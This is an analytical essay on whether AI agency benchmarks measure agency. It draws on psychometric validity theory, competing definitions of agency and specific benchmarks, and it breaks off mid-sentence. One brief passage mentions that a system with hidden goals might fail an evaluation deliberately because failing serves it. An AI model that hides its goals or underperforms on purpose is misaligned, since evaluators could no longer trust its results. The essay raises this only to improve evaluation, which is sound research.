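# Do AI agency benchmarks measure agency? The evidence for their construct validity

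## What it takes to show that a test measures a hidden trait

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. Software passes the model's command to an environment, returns the result, and lets the model choose the next command, often many times. Researchers compare agents on agentic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task requires a sequence of actions instead of a single answer. People often read the scores as a measure of a general property, agency. Whether they are right is a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a named property. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for properties such as anxiety, which, like agency, nobody can observe directly.

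Suppose that a model does well on three benchmarks. One sets block-stacking problems, where the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. Another is a text game, in which the model types commands such as "open the drawer" and reads what happens. The last is a mock shopping website, where the model has to buy an item that fits a written request and a price limit. Someone looks at the three scores and concludes that the model is highly agentic. That takes at least five inferences:

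1. From what happened in the runs to a score. If the shopping grader checks only the price, a model can buy the wrong item and still get credit.
2. From the score to other tasks of the same kind. Fifty block problems stand in for all the block problems that someone could have set.
3. From these kinds of task to different ones, such as booking travel or repairing a database.
4. From the pattern of success to a trait. The model did well because it has a lot of agency, and not because it had met the puzzles in its training data.
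5. From the trait to a prediction or a decision. Since the model is highly agentic, its owner should expect it to act on its own initiative at work, and should restrict its access.

The meaning of "agentic" doesn't matter until the fourth step. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking claims about AI systems, separates claims at the same point. It calls something that one can measure directly a criterion (such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a certain textbook) and something that one can't a construct (such as mathematical reasoning). The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. The paper's example is a system that solves International Math Olympiad problems. The claim that the system can also do textbook linear algebra needs little more evidence. The claim that it has human-expert mathematical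 reasoning needs much more, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition, and the olympiad result has little bearing on those.

Salaudeen and colleagues also argue that a benchmark that fails to measure its construct can still support some claims. Even if the shopping score is a poor measure of agency, it may be good evidence that a model can find products on similar websites, which is all that a company building a shopping assistant wants to know.

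### The working vocabulary

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the idea of construct validity, defines a construct as a postulated attribute assumed to show up in test performance. Those who have the attribute are expected, with some probability, to act in a particular way in a particular situation. A latent trait is a construct treated as a quantity that varies among test-takers and explains their scores on several tests. Agency would be a latent trait if one model had more of it than another and that difference explained why the first did better on tests involving blocks, games and shopping.

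Reliability is the consistency of a score across things that shouldn't affect it, such as which tasks the tester picked, when the test took place, and who marked the result. A text-game score is unreliable if the same model wins eight games out of ten on Monday and four out of ten on Tuesday with nothing changed. A reliable test can still measure something other than the trait it is meant to measure.

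Convergent validity is evidence that different tests of the same construct agree. If the text game and the shopping site both measure agency, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity is evidence that a test gives different results from tests of other constructs. A shopping score that ranked models exactly as a trivia quiz does would be hard to defend as a measure of agency. Researchers usually examine both kinds of evidence together in a grid of traits and test methods.

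Criterion validity is evidence that a score predicts an outcome that matters outside the test. For example, AI agents' scores on a shopping benchmark might predict how many of their real purchases customers later return. This kind of evidence doesn't require any view about what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something he does care about.

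Correlations can put rough bounds on how much of the variance (the spread) in a test's scores reflects the construct. The square of the correlation between two tests is the share of variance they have in common. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, where creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40² = 16% of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

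If agency is independent of factual knowledge, the same calculation for an invented agentic benchmark that correlates 0.90 with a trivia quiz would leave agency at most 19% of the variance. If knowledge contributes to agency, the same correlation could support the benchmark's validity. A correlation can't count for or against a test until somebody has stated what the construct should correlate with.

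### Two ways for a test to fail

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick describes two threats to validity and says that both are present in every assessment. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out part of the construct. All three benchmarks in the opening case give the model its goal. If agency includes forming goals, or keeping to one for a week, a perfect score on all three would leave that part untested.

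Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, and it can raise or lower scores. A text game that accepts only commands in a rigid format lowers the score of a model that chooses the right action but words it differently. Having a walkthrough of the game in the training data raises a model's score. Messick's example of an inflated score comes from a reading test with a passage that some readers already know well.

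Realistic tasks have this problem too. Messick thinks so-called authentic simulations are especially prone to it, because a rich context is full of clues and the ones people respond to may not belong to the construct. Long tasks also take more time to run, so a tester who wants depth will usually have fewer of them and cover less of the domain. That trade-off applies to agentic benchmarks at least as much as to the school assessments he was writing about.

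What counts as irrelevant also depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but Messick points out that it belongs to the broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, some researchers will call familiarity with web shop layouts noise in a measure of agency, and others will reply that knowing one's environment is part of being an effective agent. They disagree about what agency includes, which more data on web shops won't settle.

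### Three accounts of validity

So a good deal hangs on what fixes the meaning of the construct, and psychologists have given at least three answers.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, explaining what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of these laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and they relate observable quantities to each other, constructs to observables, and constructs to other constructs. At least some of them must involve observables. A test measures a construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

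Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could also be explained by X measuring academic aspiration. Other results help decide between these explanations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones because they make the aspiration explanation implausible.

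Successful predictions are stronger evidence of a hidden trait when they are varied. One scale of a well-known personality questionnaire was developed from work with hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone and professional actors also scored high on it, and clinicians who knew the scale would have guessed both results. No simple description of behaviour covers both groups, so such successes lend some support to an underlying construct. Results from three agentic benchmarks that share a text interface and a step-by-step format are much less varied, so they provide weaker support.

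Anyone developing an agency test would therefore have to start with the network, writing down what agency should correlate with, what it should be independent of, and what should raise or lower it, all in a form that data could contradict. Other people would also have to accept the network, and "agency" is at least as loosely defined as "aggressiveness". If person A uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and person B includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness will convince A that it doesn't.

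The network may start out crude. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Once thermometers proved more regular than touch, and kinetic theory explained why, people stopped checking them by hand. People's impressions of which models are agentic could likewise serve as an initial standard and later be replaced.

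Messick and Kane move the question from the construct to the inference. In Messick's definition, validity is a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations *and actions* that people base on scores. It belongs to the meaning of the scores, and the test as such doesn't have it. He lists six aspects to cover:

- whether the content is relevant and representative;
- whether test-takers actually use the processes that the theory describes;
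- whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct;
- whether results generalise across tasks and settings;
- whether correlations with outside measures come out as expected;
- what consequences follow from using the scores.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure of writing out the argument that leads from the responses to the conclusion and then evaluating it. The argument's usual links are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and a decision rule, which is roughly the chain in the opening case without the trait. Kane holds that the argument passes if it is complete and coherent and its assumptions are plausible. Someone defending the description "highly agentic" would therefore need evidence for every link, and also evidence that restricting the model's access because of its score does more good than harm.

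Some specialists think the word "validity" is made to cover too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that it combines two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. Separating them seems right for agentic benchmarks. A score could be an excellent guide to which model to buy without giving any insight into agency, and a single verdict of "valid" would hide that.

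Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want validation research to study the processes by which the attribute affects scores, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. An agency test would need evidence that models have something that can properly be called agency, and that changing it while holding everything else fixed changes their scores on tasks such as online shopping.

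The same three psychologists warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable can explain differences between people without describing a process inside any one of them. For example, a single dimension that orders sixty models may explain why one outscored another but not correspond to any process inside either model as it stacks blocks.

The accounts differ in how they interpret a result such as a correlation of 0.8 between the three benchmarks across many models. Cronbach and Meehl would ask whether a stated theory predicted it. Kane would say it supports one step in the argument and leaves the others open. Borsboom would say it shows very little until someone finds out what produced it.

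### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026) argues for the first account in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, largely by ruling out the alternatives.

The causal account requires that the capability exist inside the model. He finds that hard to defend, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to *possess* reasoning over and above behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, has so far mostly isolated mechanisms for narrow things, he notes, such as facts about Paris or addition, though one could hope that it will find the mechanism for reasoning. He also thinks it would be too restrictive to reserve talk of capabilities for humans, given how useful such talk is for describing and predicting what models do.

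Freiesleben also objects that Messick and Kane say much about whether an inference is warranted but little about what the construct is, which is the part that needs the most work when a notion is contested. He notes that Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The three accounts may therefore be less opposed than they look. The network could give the construct its meaning, the argument could justify how scores are used, and a causal reading could be added where there is support for it.

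The procedure has four steps, which Freiesleben works through for reasoning:

1. *Build the network before any test.* He borrows a theory of human abilities named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, which arranges narrow tasks under broad capabilities and those under a general factor. Reasoning is a weighted composite of tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. It should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.
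2. *Build a benchmark for each task and check it.* The items should represent the task and be independent of the models, which fails if they turn up in the training data. Two benchmarks built separately for the same task should agree. Where the score stands in for some real-world skill, it should predict that skill.
3. *Combine the task scores and check the correlations.* Average them with the weights from step 1, compute the result for every model on a leaderboard, and see whether reasoning correlates with what it should and fails to correlate with what it shouldn't.
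4. *Resolve the conflicts.* Where data and theory disagree, revise the benchmarks or the network and go round again.

He also points out that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, so their networks contain few correlations, whereas running another benchmark on the same language model is easy. This advantage is smaller than it might seem, because researchers calculate these correlations across models, and many models are closely related and trained on much the same text. A hundred models therefore probably provide less information than a hundred unrelated people.

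Those on Borsboom's side can object that even large correlations don't show what causes them. Three benchmarks could correlate because each draws on agency, or because newer models are better at nearly everything. Freiesleben concedes that coherence doesn't meet the causal standard, but argues that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so coherence is at least a necessary condition. If there is no such structure, coherence still partly justifies using the psychological word.

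Two tests can measure the same construct and still barely correlate. Cronbach and Meehl describe how this can happen when a second attribute helps on one test and hurts on the other. For example, a habit of long deliberation might raise an agent's block-stacking score but lower its score on a shopping test with a tight limit on steps. A missing correlation is therefore a reason to look for such an attribute before giving up the test.

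The other objection is that a mismatch between prediction and result doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, where the human theory expects the two to go together. The reasoning benchmark may be at fault, or the memory benchmark, or the theory may not hold for language models. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, because a failed prediction counts against all the assumptions behind it together and doesn't identify the false one. Cronbach and Meehl had already listed the possible explanations as a bad test, a wrong network, or an experiment that failed to test the hypothesis properly.

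Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is young and psychological theory is comparatively mature. That makes sense for reasoning, where he can draw on a theory with decades of data behind it. The presumption is weaker for agency, where anyone applying the procedure has to defend the network as well as the tests. They could also keep adjusting the network after every surprise until it fits the leaderboard results. Cronbach and Meehl's rule guards against this by treating a change to the network as a redefinition of the construct, which needs a fresh body of data before anyone relies on it.

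### The kinds of evidence

Whichever account one prefers, the evidence for or against an agency benchmark comes in a handful of kinds:

- A stated theory of agency has to predict results that could turn out otherwise.
- The content of the tasks should cover what the theory includes, without large gaps.
- Records of how models earn their scores should show them doing what the task was meant to require, and not exploiting a faulty grader or a remembered solution.
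- Experiments should move the score when they change agency and leave it roughly alone when they change something else.
- Correlations between tests should be higher among tests of agency than between those tests and tests of other things.
- Latent-factor models, which look for the few dimensions behind many scores, should find one for agency that is distinct from general ability.
- Scores should predict how agents behave outside the test, in the respects that the theory names.

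## What agency means and what each definition predicts

Anyone checking whether a benchmark measures agency first has to choose one of several definitions of agency. The choice matters in practice because the definitions differ on whether a thermostat is an agent and on what would make one language model more agentic than another.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

Much of the formal work goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its supposed beliefs and desires. Someone taking the physical stance instead predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's make-up. By Dennett's standard, a system has more agency the more an observer gains by explaining it through goals. The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain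 why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple as the rule "start heating when it gets cold".

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and tries two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly picks the best action for that goal. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the recorded actions, and A the same for the agent descriptions. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes's rule gives

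P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

"Agents and Devices" tests this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. It compares two descriptions of the triangle's path, one as an agent pursuing a goal and the other as a device reacting to its inputs. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description fitted much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, and the odds in favour of an agent were even higher, at about 98,000 to 1. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient search for it fitted the path far better than any reflex did.

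A benchmark that rewards finishing quickly would give the 66-step run a lower score, so it measures something else. But the calculation gives an observer's confidence that a system is an agent, not how much agency the system has. That confidence can grow simply because the observer has watched for longer.

### What the system would have done otherwise

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the agent-or-device calculation may class a rock that happens to plug a pipe as an agent, because it uses only what the system actually does. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The rock wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, but a firm would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

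Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. An experimenter now does the following:

1. Move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. An agent switches direction.
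2. Put the cheese back and make the ice so bad that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. An agent now picks left in order to land on the right.
3. Cut the link between where the mouse stands and whether it gets cheese, then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, its position was only a means and the cheese was the goal.

This test can give different results for a system and for the process that produced it. A thermostat fails because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, a policy learned by trial and reward generally fails once it is frozen after training, but the training process passes. Kenton and colleagues think one often has to consider the process that created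 a system when looking for goal-directed behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival formal account that ignores how a machine came about and is based on whether its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about a decision problem. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation.

Deployed language models are somewhere in between. Their weights are usually frozen, but a tester can write in the prompt that an action now has a different effect and see whether the model acts differently. Passing this test would still be a modest achievement by human standards. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its notion of "functional agency" on Kenton's definition, notes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

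### Lists of features

Regulators and others who write about governance mostly want degrees of agency, and they tend to get them from a list. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
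- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare a search engine with a system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review. The review-writing system has more agency because the search engine's user chooses every query and reads every paper. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents because the robots affect only the product they are making.

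*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each system a profile of its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of a single score. Autonomy has six levels, from a system that can act only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, through breaking a large goal into subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks and settings that a system can handle.

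Other lists overlap with these but don't match them. The philosopher Leonard Dung's "agency profile", as *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) summarises it, consists of goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes intentionality, rationality and explainability, and treats autonomy as roughly the same as intentionality. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) compiled the attributes that 21 scholarly works ascribe to agentic AI. A single author had recently coined one of them, "temporal coherence", for something close to memory. Nothing obvious stops such lists from growing, because researchers have no shared rule for deciding when two features are the same.

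Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) adopt Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of what an agent is in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, which analyses 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks. Their criteria for a good benchmark concern other things, such as realistic tasks, relevance to government work, and reporting of cost and fairness. These criteria suit their purpose, but the review doesn't establish whether the benchmarks measure Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions.

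### Frames and onlookers

Everything so far assumes that there is a fact about how agentic a system is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is such a fact only relative to a frame of reference. They start from four conditions for agency, and claim that each needs a prior choice that the system itself doesn't settle:

- *A boundary.* One could draw the line around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or around its last few layers.
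- *Being the source of its actions.* Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test can give different answers depending on which variables the model includes.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°" perfectly, so one needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule from situations to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of the rule counts.

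Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They haven't shown how much the choice of frame matters for any particular set of language models. Even if agency depends on the frame, a benchmark designer can still measure it by stating the frame and comparing models within it, and every sensible frame may give nearly the same ranking. But a score can't be quoted as the model's agency without stating the frame.

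The more radical objection comes from social science. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to machines, as part of holding someone accountable, rather than a measurable property of an individual system. They cite a study in which some people found a chatbot agentic and others didn't, and they want researchers to ask under what conditions people start treating AI systems as agents. They also suspect that talk of "increasing agency", including Chan and colleagues' version, makes it easier for companies to blame their products. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic doesn't shift responsibility away from humans.

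If Timaite and Castelle are right, no score on a planning task could measure agency, however good its statistical properties. Models could still differ in some stable way in how they pursue goals. A researcher who found such a difference could give it another name and lose little except the inferences people hoped to draw from the word "agency".

### Capability or propensity

Suppose model A is able to solve nine of ten block problems but gives up early and solves six, while model B is able to solve five and solves all five. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but is A more agentic?

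Anyone who thinks of agency as a capacity can say yes. Abel and colleagues describe agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest approximating goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can reliably carry out. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness, which they regard as a key component of agency, as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They would rank B higher on this component, because an agent can be fully goal-directed by their definition and still fail. They criticize much earlier work, including the agent-or-device calculation and the causal test, for not separating goal-directedness from ability.

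Psychologists have long measured something similar in people. In a progressive ratio task, a person has to do more and more work for the same reward. In an anagram persistence test, some of the anagrams have no solution. In both, the experimenter records how long the person keeps trying.

A capability test should therefore draw out each model's best performance, with clear instructions and every reason to continue. A propensity test has to leave the model room to stop or cut corners, and the tester also needs a separate estimate of what the model could have done. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that, without such an estimate, consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. They add that a system with hidden goals could fail a test because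 failing is useful to it, which is one reason they also examine a model's internal activity.

Defining agency as a propensity seems more useful than defining it as a capacity when asking what agentic benchmarks measure. If agency is just the ability to complete long tasks, "agentic" adds little to "capable", and the interesting claims (that a model will take the initiative, or keep going when nobody is watching) don't follow from the score. But this is a choice of definition, and preferring the capacity definition isn't a factual mistake.

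### One trait or a profile

The agent-or-device calculation and the causal test each give one answer per system, while the lists give several. This difference reflects a distinction that determines which statistics count as evidence.

Suppose first that agency is a trait that *causes* good results on agentic tests. Scores on those tests should then correlate. If two tests each correlate 0.7 with the trait and have nothing else in common, they correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. Agentic tests should also be roughly interchangeable, so dropping one makes the measurement somewhat less precise but doesn't change what the rest measure.

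If "agency" is the name of a total *composed* of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, these parts can be uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, without anything being wrong with the total. A cost-of-living index, for example, includes both rent and the price of bread, and it would be no worse if bread got cheaper in years when rents rose. Leaving out rent, however, would change what the index measures.

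Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale is clearly composed. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is:

| Impact | Simulated | Through humans | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale gives a 3 both to an agent with near-total control of a simulated world and to a robot that can make only minor changes to a real room. Using the scale doesn't require assuming that one underlying quality produced both scores, because it is meant to track potential impact and the associated risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that its weightings may need adjusting for particular uses.

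*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning in an experiment. It raises an AI's autonomy across scenarios without changing its efficacy, generality or goal complexity, and treats the result as greater agency. This works if agency is an index, because raising one component raises the total. If agency were instead an underlying trait that autonomy reflects, giving a system more freedom would increase its autonomy without increasing its agency.

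Weak correlations between agentic tests are strong evidence against the view that agency is a single trait, but hardly any evidence against the view that it is an index composed of several parts. Strong correlations could come from a single trait, but also from companies building all the features into the same products. Anyone who defends an index has to show that it includes the right parts, that the weights are defensible and that the total predicts something. I think the lists of features best fit a mixed position, in which the total is composed but each part is a trait of its own. Two tests of autonomy should then agree with each other, even if tests of autonomy don't agree with tests of efficacy.

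### The model or the model in its harness

A language model can't follow a week-old instruction unless something stores it. If the model has a file for notes, it may keep to the same goal all week. Did the file make the model more agentic, or did it reveal agency the model already had?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel answer that the same underlying model's profile "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools built around it. Chan and colleagues likewise ascribe agency to an algorithmic system. Abel and colleagues would call this a choice of boundary. By contrast, people who rank models by agency without mentioning the harness (the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the action loop) treat agency as a property that the model keeps when the harness changes. They could compare the notes file to a pair of glasses, which lets a test measure reading ability but isn't part of that ability.

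To support a claim about models, a tester has to run several of them in the same harness, then repeat the comparison in other harnesses, because one harness may suit one model better than the rest. If the claim is about complete systems, the tester should run each one as its users will and report the harness with the score. A leaderboard on which every company enters its own model in its own harness can support claims about those systems, but it doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model.

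### Five predictions

Here is a candidate for the network that Cronbach and Meehl's approach requires, with agency as a property on which language models differ:

1. *Different agency tests agree beyond what general capability explains.* This is convergent validity with overall capability held fixed.
2. *Agency tests separate from tests of knowledge and one-shot reasoning.* This is discriminant validity, and it leaves room for some correlation.
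3. *Changing the goal or its value changes behaviour accordingly.* A model that has to find the cheapest kettle should search differently from one that has to find the best-reviewed kettle. Changes with no bearing on the goal should make little difference.
4. *The ordering of models survives a change of format and harness.* If one model beats another through a text interface, it should usually also win through screenshots or with a different set of tools.
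5. *Scores predict persistence and initiative in real use.* High scorers should continue for longer after a setback at work, and should more often take useful steps that nobody spelled out.

The definitions differ a great deal in how many of these they imply:

| Definition | 1. Agreement | 2. Separation | 3. Goal change | 4. Stable order | 5. Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Silent | Silent | Implied | Silent | In part |
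| Agent-or-device calculation | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Causal test | Silent | Silent | Implied | Silent | Silent |
| Propensity to use one's abilities | If general across tasks | Implied | Implied | If it belongs to the model | Persistence |
| Profile of features | Within each feature only | In part | For goal-directedness | Rejected across harnesses | In part |
| Frame-dependent agency | Within a frame | Within a frame | Within a frame | Not across frames | Within a frame |
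| Attribution by people | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

"Rejected" in the last row means rejected as evidence of agency, since Timaite and Castelle needn't deny that the correlations might turn up.

The formal definitions imply surprisingly little about the five predictions, because they were written to determine whether something is an agent, while the predictions are mostly about differences between things that might all be agents. Prediction 3 is the one that the causal test directly supports, and psychologists use a similar criterion to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is relatively insensitive to the value of the outcome. But every model on a leaderboard might meet this criterion equally well, which would be a reason to call them all agents but would give no basis for ranking them.

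Prediction 1 assumes a common cause, so its failure for the total score would not count against the view that agency is a profile. Prediction 2 is a problem for the capacity reading because carrying out longer and more complicated plans takes a good deal of reasoning. Under that reading, agency tests should correlate highly with reasoning tests.

Arghal and colleagues ran a mild test of prediction 4 on a single model. They rotated and mirrored the grid mazes it had to cross, which left the difficulty unchanged, and found no significant change in its behaviour. This is encouraging, but an ordering needs at least two models, and mirroring a maze is a much smaller change than using a new harness.

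Prediction 5 combines persistence and initiative, and a model can show one without the other. Persistence fits the propensity definition, but a tester has to exclude models that are merely stuck, because Everitt and colleagues warn that language models can fall into loops of repeating the same output. A definition that mentions only a *given* goal implies nothing about initiative, because it doesn't cover what a model does when nobody has given it a goal. Chan and colleagues' underspecification and the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity at least partly cover this.

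Benchmark scores can be read as amounts of a single trait that a model keeps across settings only if predictions 1, 2 and 4 hold. Using the scores to infer how a model behaves at work also requires prediction 5. If 3 and 5 held but 1 and 4 failed, a profile of each complete system would describe the data better, and the leaderboard would need to score each feature separately and list the harness for every entry.

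## What the tasks cover and what they leave out

A benchmark gives evidence only about the parts of agency that its tasks require. The best-known benchmarks consist of planning problems, games, or tasks that involve using tools and computers. Their designers describe what the benchmarks measure in quite different terms, and several never claim to measure agency.

### Planning problems

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives language models the kind of problem that researchers in automated planning have long used to compare planning programs. In the blocks version, the model receives a list of allowed moves (pick up, unstack, put down or stack one block at a time), a solved example, and a new arrangement with a goal. It writes the whole plan in one reply, and a program checks whether the plan would work. The model never sees the result of a move, so PlanBench isn't an agentic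 benchmark. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, it measures planning and reasoning about change.

Two of PlanBench's eight tests involve a change to the situation or the goal. In the replanning test, the block in the hand unexpectedly ends up on top of another block partway through a plan. The prompt reports this change, so the model doesn't have to notice it. The test of "robustness to goal reformulation" reorders, drops or adds conditions of a goal and checks whether the model still produces a working plan. This tests whether the model can recognise an old goal in new words, which is a different skill from giving up one goal for another.

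The problems are also small. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that PlanBench's blocks tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Its own tasks go up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the paper's 360 new tasks from eight domains, while Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234.

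That result depends on which domains are included. In Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Without Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks than Gemini, 211 to 201.

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests something closer to what people mean by an agent. The model gets a request for a trip of three to seven days and searches a fixed database of about four million entries with six tools. It can keep notes, and it has 30 steps to deliver an itinerary. Scripts then check eight commonsense constraints, such as not repeating restaurants, and the user's conditions, such as a budget. The main score counts only plans that satisfy all of these, which is harsh because an agent that met each commonsense constraint 95% of the time, independently, would meet all eight in only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of its plans.

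Xie and colleagues present TravelPlanner as a test of tool use and complex planning under several constraints. They say that travel planning "requires strong agency", meaning that the agent has to find information for itself. The phrase describes the task, and they don't offer the pass rate as a measure of agency.

### Games

BALROG, which claims to test agentic abilities, puts a model into six existing games. They range from simple grid worlds with short instructions to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people a long time to master. At each turn the model reads a description of its situation, sometimes with an image, and picks an action. It gets credit for how far it progresses, even if it doesn't win.

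ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small original games on a grid of coloured cells. The model gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning by playing. Its score depends on the levels it completes and the number of actions it takes compared with people.

### Work with tools and computers

Each question in GAIA has one short answer, but finding it takes some searching, for example through web pages and attached files. The score is the share of answers that match the reference. The GAIA paper describes it as a benchmark for general AI assistants.

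In OSWorld, the model operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing, and it sees the screen through screenshots or a text listing of what is on it. A script then checks the state of the machine, for example whether a spreadsheet has the right contents. The OSWorld paper describes the benchmark as a test of multimodal agents (those that handle images as well as text) on open-ended computer tasks.

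Tau-bench makes the model a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. The model gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state, and the benchmark also reports how often a model succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. Its successor, tau²-bench, also lets the customer use tools. Both benchmarks cover dealing with users and following rules reliably.

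Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a technical job, such as building a program from source, and checks the result with automated tests. It claims to measure how well agents do realistic work in a terminal.

### The coverage table

One more travel benchmark belongs in the comparison, because it tests things that the others mostly leave out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, simulate conversations in which the traveller's needs change, the weather turns or a venue closes. At each turn the model has to produce a timed itinerary, ask for clarification, or report that no plan is possible. If Hₜ₋₁ is the set of requirements in force after the last turn, the new set is

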